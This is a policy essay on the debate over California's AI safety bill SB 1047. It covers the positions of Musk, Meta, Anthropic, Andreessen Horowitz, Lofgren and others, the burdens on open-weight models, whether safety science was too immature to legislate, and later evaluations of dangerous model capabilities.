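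Musk may have meant what he said when he endorsed the bill. He had warned about dangerous AI for years and helped found OpenAI partly because of those fears. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI and had ties to one of the bill's sponsors, also had a lot to do with the endorsement. This is a guess by a supporter of the bill, though a plausible one.

Musk also had reasons to want to hinder his competitors. He had sued OpenAI earlier that month, and OpenAI had announced its opposition to the bill five days before he endorsed it. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A sceptic could see both the letter and the endorsement as attempts to slow down companies that were ahead of him.

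SB 1047 was a poor way to hurt OpenAI, though. OpenAI already had a safety framework and staff to run it, while xAI had no published framework and little experience writing one. xAI would probably have had to do more new work to comply than its rivals. The bill also contained no pause, so a developer that took reasonable care could have kept training larger models as fast as before. Sincere support therefore looks like a better explanation than commercial motives, although annoying OpenAI may have been a welcome side effect.

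Astral Codex Ten lists xAI as a supporter, but its main evidence is a post in which Musk, the company's owner, gave his personal opinion. Musk didn't say which duties xAI was ready to meet or what its safety plan would contain. The company later published its framework months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul, which suggests that the endorsement hadn't led to much preparation inside xAI.

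Some smaller AI companies also backed the bill. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, mentions support from several start-ups and from Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. The start-ups included Imbue and Magic, which both train models. Magic had already written its own safety policy, which Anthropic's July letter listed beside those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies' support shows that start-ups were divided over the bill. They had less to lose by supporting it than a large developer would have, because few of them were close to spending $100 million on a single model.

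### The employees' letter

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, about 120 current and former employees of frontier developers published a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

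The signatories came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The best known had ties to these companies:

- **Google:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who left the company in 2023
- **OpenAI and Anthropic:** Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and who moved to Anthropic in May 2024
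- **xAI:** Robert Keele, its head of legal affairs.

Keele's signature is in one respect better evidence about xAI than Musk's post. As the company's top lawyer, Keele would have had to work out how to comply with the bill, and would have understood what the attorney general could do if xAI failed to comply. But he signed as an individual, so his signature didn't commit xAI to anything.

The statement is most useful as evidence on whether developers could do what the bill required. Many of the signatories had worked at the companies that would have to run the tests, and they reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, which had told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden". Current employees of OpenAI, Google or Meta who signed were also publicly contradicting their employer, which people rarely do unless they feel strongly.

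The statement is much weaker evidence of what most employees thought. The companies employed thousands of people in AI, those who cared most about safety were the most likely to sign, and former employees could sign with little risk to their careers. The short statement also didn't answer Kwon's main argument, which was about whether California or the federal government should require safety tests. An engineer's knowledge that a test is feasible doesn't settle that question.

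## Would the bill have harmed open models and small companies?

SB 1047's thresholds excluded nearly every small company, but many start-ups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies give away. Meta, technology investors and several prominent academics argued that the bill would discourage those releases and so hurt businesses it didn't regulate. This argument was partly right, because the bill could have stopped a developer from publishing a very dangerous model while still allowing the developer to offer it as a private service. Some opponents also falsely claimed that the bill covered start-ups directly and that founders could go to jail for failing to predict misuse.

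### Meta's argument

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024. He shared the goal of safe development but objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also complained that the bill relied on safety standards that didn't exist yet.

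Meta mainly argued that a company loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, because other people can retrain the model on their own computers and the company can't stop them or even find out. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* reported that Meta's letter called the bill's obligations "disproportionate" because a developer might be held responsible for what those people did. A cautious company would then keep its weights private.

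Losing open models would hurt small companies, because few of them can afford to train a large model from scratch. By August 2024, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

Meta also had a business interest in open release. In July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes his essay and also Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission. She told an audience of founders that open-weight models help "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Her agency was suing Meta at the time, so she had no reason to favour the company, but she was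 talking about open models in general, not the bill.

Two well-known computer scientists made similar arguments. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford called the bill "troubling" and feared it would protect the largest companies at the expense of universities and small firms. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) notes that her institute received money from Google and IBM. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said he would have trouble working out how to comply. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he wanted laws against harmful uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography made without consent.

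### Did the bill cover start-ups?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that SB 1047 would burden start-ups directly. It said that even young start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted only spending on compute for a single model. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had passed the compute threshold by July. A start-up might have passed it later, but a company that can spend $100 million on compute for one model isn't small in any ordinary sense.

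The firm was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and the July text defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of compute. The firm correctly complained that the text set no minimum cost for such fine-tuning, but at Understanding AI's estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a start-up would have had to spend around $30 million on fine-tuning to become a developer.

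The bill's fine-tuning threshold applied only to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model yet existed. Andreessen Horowitz warned that GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the largest version of Llama 3.1 already exceeded that threshold, but all three were original models, so it did not apply to them.

The firm compared the compute threshold to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison would have suited the bill the Senate passed in May, but in June Wiener had added the $100 million floor, which would have exempted ever larger models as compute got cheaper. Understanding AI wrote that the floor might even make the bill "toothless" if developers learned to build powerful models for less.

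Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, objected in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that nobody knew what the $100 million included, and asked whether it covered salaries and buying data. The bill counted only the cost of computing power at market prices, which largely resolved that question. He had a better point about failed or preliminary training runs, which the bill didn't mention.

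Some companies with little reason to worry were confused about who the bill covered. The head of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego company that makes weather forecasts with AI, feared that he would be liable if an arsonist used a forecast to start a fire. GovTech reports that he knew his company wasn't covered but thought it might be as its models grew. Even then, he would have been liable only if he had spent over $100 million on one model's compute, failed in one of his duties, and materially enabled a catastrophe with information that an ordinary person couldn't reasonably find elsewhere.

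Andreessen Horowitz also objected on constitutional grounds that SB 1047 would burden interstate commerce far more than it would benefit California. In the same letter, it argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state, because the text never said that it applied to companies doing business there. Wiener insisted that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, but the firm was right about the text. Even the final definition of "developer" doesn't mention the state. A court would probably still have applied the law to models sold in California. But if developers could have avoided it by moving, the burden on other states would have been much smaller than the firm claimed.

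### Could founders go to jail?

More than 130 founders signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. They claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The journalist Lovely correctly calls this "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*.

The claim came from a clause requiring a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly stating something false under oath, so an officer who sincerely but wrongly judged a model safe would not have committed it. Hiding a failed test might have been perjury.

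A more reasonable worry lay behind the claim. Until June, the bill required a developer seeking an exemption to certify before training that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but that nobody could know how a future jury would view a prediction about general-purpose technology. California law strengthens his point a little. It treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true like a knowing lie, so an officer would have been wise to label every estimate as an estimate.

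The legislature removed that exemption in June, but the yearly certificate remained. Andreessen Horowitz argued in August that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates much less informative. That objection to the perjury clause is sensible even if nobody would go to jail for an honest mistake. The August amendments then removed the clause.

### Did every copy need a kill switch?

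In this debate, a "kill switch" meant a way for the original developer to turn off copies of a model that other people had downloaded. No version of the bill clearly required one. The early June text limited shutdown to computers controlled by the developer or by a company operating a computing cluster. It also exempted models released under standard public licences, though the California Chamber of Commerce fairly called that wording hard to interpret.

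The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified the definition of a full shutdown on 18 June and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". A developer could meet the requirement by being able to turn off its own machines. The bill didn't require a switch built into the model's code, the kind of switch that Andreessen Horowitz warned hackers would exploit.

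Andreessen Horowitz did find a flaw in the new wording. The shutdown definition covered derivatives "controlled by a developer", but the line above listed "a covered model" without that limit. The firm concluded that a developer would have to be able to shut down a covered model wherever it was. The flaw probably had no practical effect, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a downloaded copy is outside the developer's control. A careful lawyer would still have wanted it fixed, and the California Legislature's final text adds the missing words.

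### Critics with different interests

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and belongs to a nonprofit foundation, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models made by others. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in open release, but none of the three was likely to train a covered model soon.

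Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised CalCompute, the bill's planned public computing cluster. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, to limit the regulator's freedom to change the thresholds, and to broaden the definition of open source, because many published models carry some use restrictions. They also doubted that a developer could identify tests that would give it reasonable assurance about every modified copy of its model.

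The August amendments addressed part of this concern. The legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard with a long history in the courts, and dropped the definition of open source. But the final bill still required developers to consider what others might do to a published model. According to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*, Mozilla still objected that AI was becoming as closed and concentrated as the internet had, and that SB 1047 would make this worse.

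Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, raised a concern that the industry mostly overlooked. He told Goldman that groups of academics, charities and public bodies also train models, which help scientists and regulators understand the technology. Very few of these groups could spend $100 million on compute, so the bill would rarely have applied to them. But a government-funded project might have reached that figure, and it would then have had the same duties as Meta.

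### When publishing would have been unlawful

Midha claimed that the bill made developers responsible for "any misuse", even by someone who had altered the model, and compared this to blaming a carmaker for every crash in a modified car. He was right that the bill could sometimes have held a developer responsible for a model that someone else had altered, but "any" was wrong, because a developer that had met its duties would have owed nothing.

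The final bill barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *or a derivative* would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each finds that its model could guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. The first company keeps its weights private. It trains the model to refuse such requests, screens what users type and bans anyone who keeps trying. If these safeguards work well, it can probably release the model lawfully.

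The second company wants to publish its weights. It can train the same refusals into the model, but someone else can remove them for a few dollars, and the company can't screen or ban users. To publish lawfully, it would probably have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, for example by leaving certain research papers out of the training data. It would also have to test how easily someone could put the knowledge back. If restoring it proved cheap and easy, the company would have to keep the model private. This assumes that a court wouldn't read the drafting error in the definition of derivatives literally and excuse the company.

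The committee's June analysis described the original developer as responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model through a very large amount of fine-tuning, and commented, "It is not clear that this is possible." The bill never required a guarantee, and the final text required reasonable care. But a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still find the remaining risk too high to publish the model.

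Wiener had accepted some limit on open release from the start. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) promised to protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", but said that developers of extremely powerful open models would have to install safeguards if they found hazardous capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter, telling Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

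For biological weapons, Mowshowitz's answer is convincing. A company can withdraw a private model within hours of discovering a danger, but it cannot recall published weights. Suppose that publishing a model would bring its users $2 billion in benefits and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm from the 1,000 expected deaths is $10 billion. That is five times the benefit, and a law that prevented the release would be justified.

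His answer is weaker for cyberattacks. Understanding AI points out that a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders fix them, and that nobody bans trucks because someone might turn one into a bomb. If the same $2 billion release added a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, the expected harm would be only $10 million. Courts can generally consider the benefits of a risky activity in negligence cases, so the developer would have had a good case for publishing.

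Even so, Meta might not have released the model. A company that gives a model away keeps only a small part of the benefit. If Meta expected to gain $5 million from the release, a 1% chance that a court would wrongly order it to pay $1 billion would outweigh that gain, because the expected loss would be $10 million. Meta would then withhold the model, even though it was worth far more to everyone else. This is the strongest version of Meta's objection, and no amendment fully resolved it. Ordinary negligence law already created some of the same risk, but SB 1047 would have increased it.

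The problem had not yet arisen in August 2024. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the bill's threshold. Start-ups could have kept using every open model then available.

### What the objections reveal about motive

Meta stood to gain from a weaker bill, but its argument about published weights was still sound. It doesn't count against Meta or Mozilla that they kept making the argument after August, since the problem remained. But repeating an objection that the legislature had already resolved suggests that the speaker had other reasons for opposing the bill or hadn't checked the text.

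Representative Zoe Lofgren still objected to the "kill switch" on 7 August, seven weeks after the committee had clarified it. Wiener explained again in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the shutdown requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession. Lofgren wasn't selling AI models, so she had most likely relied on an outdated account of the bill.

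Andreessen Horowitz kept arguing that the bill covered start-ups after Wiener had added the $100 million floor to exclude them. Wiener had also asked the firm for detailed amendments, but its letter of 2 August offered no replacement wording. Midha had already said in June that he wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed only at people who misuse models. No redrafting of SB 1047 could have satisfied him, because the bill's purpose was to place duties on developers. He may well have believed that zero liability was the best policy, but the firm's complaints about particular clauses are still weak evidence of why it opposed the bill.

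Meta has since become much less committed to open release, although SB 1047 never took effect. In its February 2025 safety framework, Meta said it would withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk. It had therefore accepted that some models were too dangerous to publish, provided that Meta itself made the decision. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, but said it hoped to open later versions.

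American open models lost their lead even though SB 1047 was vetoed. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, had told Local News Matters that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. By 2026 the leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

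## Was safety science too immature for a law, and when is saying so a deflection?

In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe. People on both sides of the debate over SB 1047 accepted this but drew different conclusions. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the bill should wait for more study, Anthropic thought the state should let developers choose their own precautions, and the bill's sponsors thought a duty of reasonable care would work anyway. The lack of tests was a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules but not to reject rules altogether, because much of the bill would have made developers produce the missing evidence.

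### Lofgren's argument for waiting

In her letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Her argument had four steps:

- Developers have no standardised tests that could tell them with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm.
- SB 1047 bases their liability on guidance that doesn't exist yet.
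- Requirements based on undeveloped science may fail to protect the public.
- The legislature should therefore put the bill aside for further study.

The argument's first step, that safety science was immature, was largely right and stayed right for some time. After his veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, as quoted by the California State Senate. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), still found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and called the available evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc".

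The second step of the argument fails. Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST, but developers would only have had to consider it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, corrected this in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply to Lofgren and eight other House Democrats. Gandhi added that NIST had published detailed guidance in July, though it was only a draft. Liability would have depended on reasonable care, which courts can judge without an official test. They judge doctors by what competent doctors do, even though many medical questions are unsettled.

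Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her mistaken claim about NIST and joined the opposition, citing the bill's "lack of developed technical standards and guidance".

The argument also has a gap between its last two steps. A law that might not work is worse than waiting only if it costs more than the delay, and Lofgren didn't compare the two costs. For example, if SB 1047 would have cost developers $50 million a year in total, and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the law would be worth its cost as long as it cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Immature science makes it hard to know whether the law would do that, but doesn't show that it would fail.

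Lofgren also didn't say what further study had to find. On 19 August, she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the House science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). After five years of hearings, anyone asking for more study should have explained what was still missing and who would supply it.

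In this second letter, which took account of the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saw no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. But they supported the whistleblower protections, and praised the new public reporting requirements for shedding light on frontier systems and "their true risks". These parts of the bill would have helped produce the evidence they said was missing. Supporting them was consistent with rejecting the bill as a whole, but not with arguing that too little was known to require anything.

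They also suggested preventing chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in a different way, by controlling the physical tools needed to make the weapons. This is sensible because it works whatever software the attacker uses. But it does nothing about cyberattacks, and the federal government could have tightened those controls whether or not California passed SB 1047.

### Anthropic's two conclusions

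In July, Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". It concluded that the state shouldn't prescribe what a safety plan contains, because early rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

This argument also depends on developers correcting their mistakes faster than a legislature or an agency would. They probably would, because a developer sees its own test results first and can rewrite a plan in weeks. But it also has to want to look for its mistakes, which is why Anthropic proposed making developers liable after a catastrophe.

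Anthropic was less doubtful about its own practices. In the same letter, it called its Responsible Scaling Policy "an effective means of managing the risks" of increasingly capable models, but also wrote that the models of the time mostly couldn't cause a catastrophe, so the policy had not yet faced a serious test. If the state couldn't know which precautions worked, Anthropic had limited grounds for confidence in its own policy.

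By 21 August, Anthropic had also concluded from the same premise that a law should push companies to invest in safety research. Companies would have a reason to do so if their liability depended on the quality of their safety plans.

It is doubtful that liability leads to research, because it can also lead a company to avoid learning about dangers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case in which Ford's internal documents helped to defeat the company. A developer might therefore decide not to run a test whose results could be used against it. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring developers to run tests, keep the records and hire an auditor. Liability alone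 would have been a less reliable way to improve the science.

### Which duties needed mature science?

The sponsors responded to the lack of standards by arguing that reasonable care depends on what people know. A careful developer runs crude tests if those are all that exist and switches to better ones when they appear, so the legal standard rises without a new law. Gandhi argued that society shouldn't wait for "perfect information about risk" before reducing it.

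In April, CalChamber (2024) complained that the draft bill required developers to certify a model's safety with a certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". That was a fair criticism of that draft, but the final bill didn't demand certainty.

A standard that rises with knowledge requires the least of developers when the dangers are poorly understood, a drawback its supporters rarely mentioned. Suppose that in 2026 a model helped someone attack a water system by a method nobody had thought to test. If the developer had run every test its competitors ran and taken ordinary care to look for other dangers, it would probably have owed no damages. The bill would have made companies use existing knowledge and add to it, but it couldn't have protected the public from dangers nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

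Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information.

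Most of SB 1047 was process regulation by this definition. The safety plan, test records, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections were all rules about how developers work or what they disclose. They closely match the fifteen policies that Casper and colleagues recommend for gathering evidence. One of the fifteen would let courts compare a developer's documentation with its peers' documentation. SB 1047 included this policy, but none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 had it.

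The main substantive rule was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lofgren's argument is strongest here, because a court relying on poor tests might wrongly block a useful model or allow a dangerous one. A duty to write a plan also becomes more substantive if a judge can find the plan inadequate. So weak science could have justified narrowing the release ban and the review of plans while keeping the rest of the bill.

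### Were the risks speculative?

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about the risk of catastrophe as well as about tests. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, thought catastrophic misuse was a serious prospect and urged Newsom to approve the bill. Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and NetChoice and its allies called such harms "entirely theoretical".

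The academic sceptics made a more careful argument. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote both the book and Casado.

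SB 1047 required a developer to ask whether a particular model could materially help someone cause a critical harm, and a developer can investigate much of that. For example, it can give one group of biology students the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires similar skills. This also measures the marginal risk that Casado asked about. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check a claim such as "a 5% chance of catastrophe this decade", but the bill didn't depend on numbers like that.

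Lofgren's evidence for her claim about mass casualties was weaker than it looked. She cited a February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models, but SB 1047 was aimed at models trained with more compute than any that existed at the time. The good record of smaller models is weak evidence that larger, more capable ones will be safe. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

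Bommasani and colleagues add that policymakers needn't see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The comparison shows that prediction can be good evidence, but it gives no reason to trust any particular forecast about AI, because physicists understood nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands how a future AI model will behave.

Bengio led an international scientific report in which 96 experts tried to establish what they agreed on. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the report as finding clear evidence that AI contributed to scams, sexual abuse images, bias and privacy violations. The evidence was unclear but growing for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

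A legislature can't settle such a dispute, but it can consider what a law would do if each side were right. If the sceptics were right, developers would pay for tests and audits that found nothing. If Hinton and Bengio were right, the same tests might prevent a disaster. This comparison favours testing, but only if there is some evidence that the danger is real. Otherwise the same reasoning would justify a cheap precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. The developers had supplied some evidence when they promised to test for these harms and when Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons.

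### Five tests of a deflective appeal

A deflective appeal is an appeal to safety research or missing evidence that serves to put off binding rules and names no rule the speaker would accept. Five questions help to identify one:

1. **Does it name the missing result?** Researchers can eventually supply a test of whether a model helps a novice make a virus. Nobody can ever supply "more research" in general, because there is always more to do.
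2. **Does it state a rule the speaker would accept, now or later?** Someone who argues that it is too early for a law should be able to say what would make it late enough.
3. **Does the conclusion follow?** If nobody knows which test is best, that is a reason to let developers choose between tests, but not to let them skip testing.
4. **Does the speaker accept a cost?** A company might pay for independent research, give outsiders access to its models or delay a release.
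5. **Does the speaker apply the same doubt to its own releases?** If tests are too poor to show that a model is dangerous, they are also too poor to show that it is safe.

The second question matters most, because someone who names a serious rule isn't just asking for delay.

### The tobacco industry's calls for research

The tobacco industry is a good test of these questions because lawsuits later made its internal documents public. By 1954 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty, while private research they funded confirmed the danger. The manufacturers also supported organisations that would call for more studies, and one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product".

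The tobacco industry failed the first test. It kept asking for more research after each major finding, including the Surgeon General's 1964 report, so it is hard to see what result would have satisfied it. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, when it already had that report, to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

The second test is harder to apply. The tobacco companies did accept a rule when they lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets in place of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal regulation then preempted tougher state efforts. A speaker can therefore technically pass the second test by accepting a rule too weak to matter. For the test to be useful, the rule has to address the same danger that supposedly needs more research.

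The conclusion didn't follow either. Scientists still had questions about how smoking caused cancer, but that was no reason to keep smokers ignorant of the evidence that it did. A warning is a small burden, and a government can withdraw it if later research proves it wrong.

The companies spent money on research, but this was hardly a sacrifice, because the delay protected their sales. They had to pay large sums only after the states sued. A 1998 settlement required the four largest companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The companies also failed the fifth test badly, because they demanded strict proof that cigarettes were dangerous while selling cigarettes that their own research had found harmful.

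S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the effect of the demand depends on who has to wait while the research is done. Drug regulators demand scientific proof before a company can sell a new medicine, which delays the product rather than the rule.

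AI developers in 2024 differed from tobacco companies in two important ways. Cigarettes had already killed many people, while the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened. Several developers also published their safety frameworks and talked openly about catastrophic risks, which no cigarette company would have done in 1954. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

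### The tests applied to the letters on SB 1047

The table applies the five tests to three positions on the bill.

| Test | Lofgren and Eshoo | Anthropic | NetChoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing result named? | Partly: standards, benchmarks and evaluations, but not how good they must be | Partly: established best practices, perhaps within two or three years | No: only that no mass-casualty event had happened |
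| Acceptable rule stated? | Yes: whistleblower protection, public reporting, federal controls on weapon-making tools | Yes: a compulsory safety plan and liability for catastrophes | Only laws against people who misuse models |
| Does the conclusion follow? | For the release ban, but not for reporting duties | For flexible rules, but less clearly for no early review | No: a lack of past disasters doesn't show that future models are safe |
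| Cost accepted? | Doesn't apply, since they sold no models | Yes: possible damages | None for developers |
| Same doubt applied to releases? | Doesn't apply | Partly: it trusted its own untested policy | No: it released no models, but members had promised to test for harms it called theoretical |

Anthropic does best of the three, mainly because it offered to accept a legal duty that could cost it a lot of money. NetChoice does worst because its proposal to punish only those who misuse a model would have left developers with no new duties, however strong the evidence became. The lack of evidence therefore can't have been its main objection.

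Casado passes the first test better than most, since researchers can measure marginal risk, but he didn't say how much would justify a law. His colleague Anjney Midha wanted developers to have no liability at all, a position that no measurement would change.

Meta complained in June 2024 that SB 1047 relied on safety standards that didn't exist. The next month it released the largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights it could never recall. Meta had tested the model and may well have been right that it was safe, but it decided to release it based on methods it considered too undeveloped for a law. A company can reply that its tests are good enough for current models but not for future ones. It would then need to explain what it plans to do when one of those future models is ready for release.

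KQED reported that prominent people in the industry who had raised safety concerns were dismissing those same concerns as science fiction while they fought the bill. People can change their minds, but they should explain why, particularly if they do so when a law is about to pass.

### Objections to the tests

No one can tell a writer's motive from a letter. The tobacco industry's bad faith became certain only when its private research came to light, and nobody has produced similar documents about the opponents of SB 1047. The five tests are therefore for judging arguments, not sincerity. An honest person in a hurry may write a vague letter, and a lobbyist can name an acceptable rule that has no chance of passing. People's later actions are better evidence of their motives.

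Lofgren, for example, repeated after the veto that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data", and again didn't specify which data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then wrote to members of Congress who had asked for the veto, urging them to lead on the provisions they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). That was a fair challenge, since the members could now pursue those provisions without the parts of SB 1047 they disliked.

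People with nothing to gain also argued that safety science was too immature for a law. Lofgren had no model to sell, and Narayanan and Kapoor are better known for criticising the industry's claims than for defending them. Making the argument is therefore not in itself a sign of commercial interest. But a company can repeat an honest person's argument for its own reasons, which the tests are meant to reveal.

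Another objection is that an opponent of a bad bill has no duty to write a better one. This is right for someone who would oppose a law at any time, but it is less convincing from someone who says "not yet", which implies that a law would be acceptable later.

Casper and colleagues worry that industry also shapes the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science professors they examined had worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

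Their most specific example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of its seventeen authors had business ties that the article didn't disclose. They included a vice president of AI research at Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a critic of SB 1047 who had co-founded the AI company World Labs. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming those affiliations.

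The authors should have disclosed those ties, which are a reason to check their argument carefully but don't make it wrong. Some of them also did more than argue for delay, later reaching conclusions close to those of Casper and colleagues. Li co-led the group that wrote the 2025 California report, and Rishi Bommasani was a lead author of both documents. The California report took no position on particular bills, but it treated gaps in the evidence as a reason for companies to disclose more, report harmful incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models.

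### What the evidence has shown since

Evidence about dangerous capabilities grew quickly after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues report that by mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

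Cyber capabilities have since improved even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

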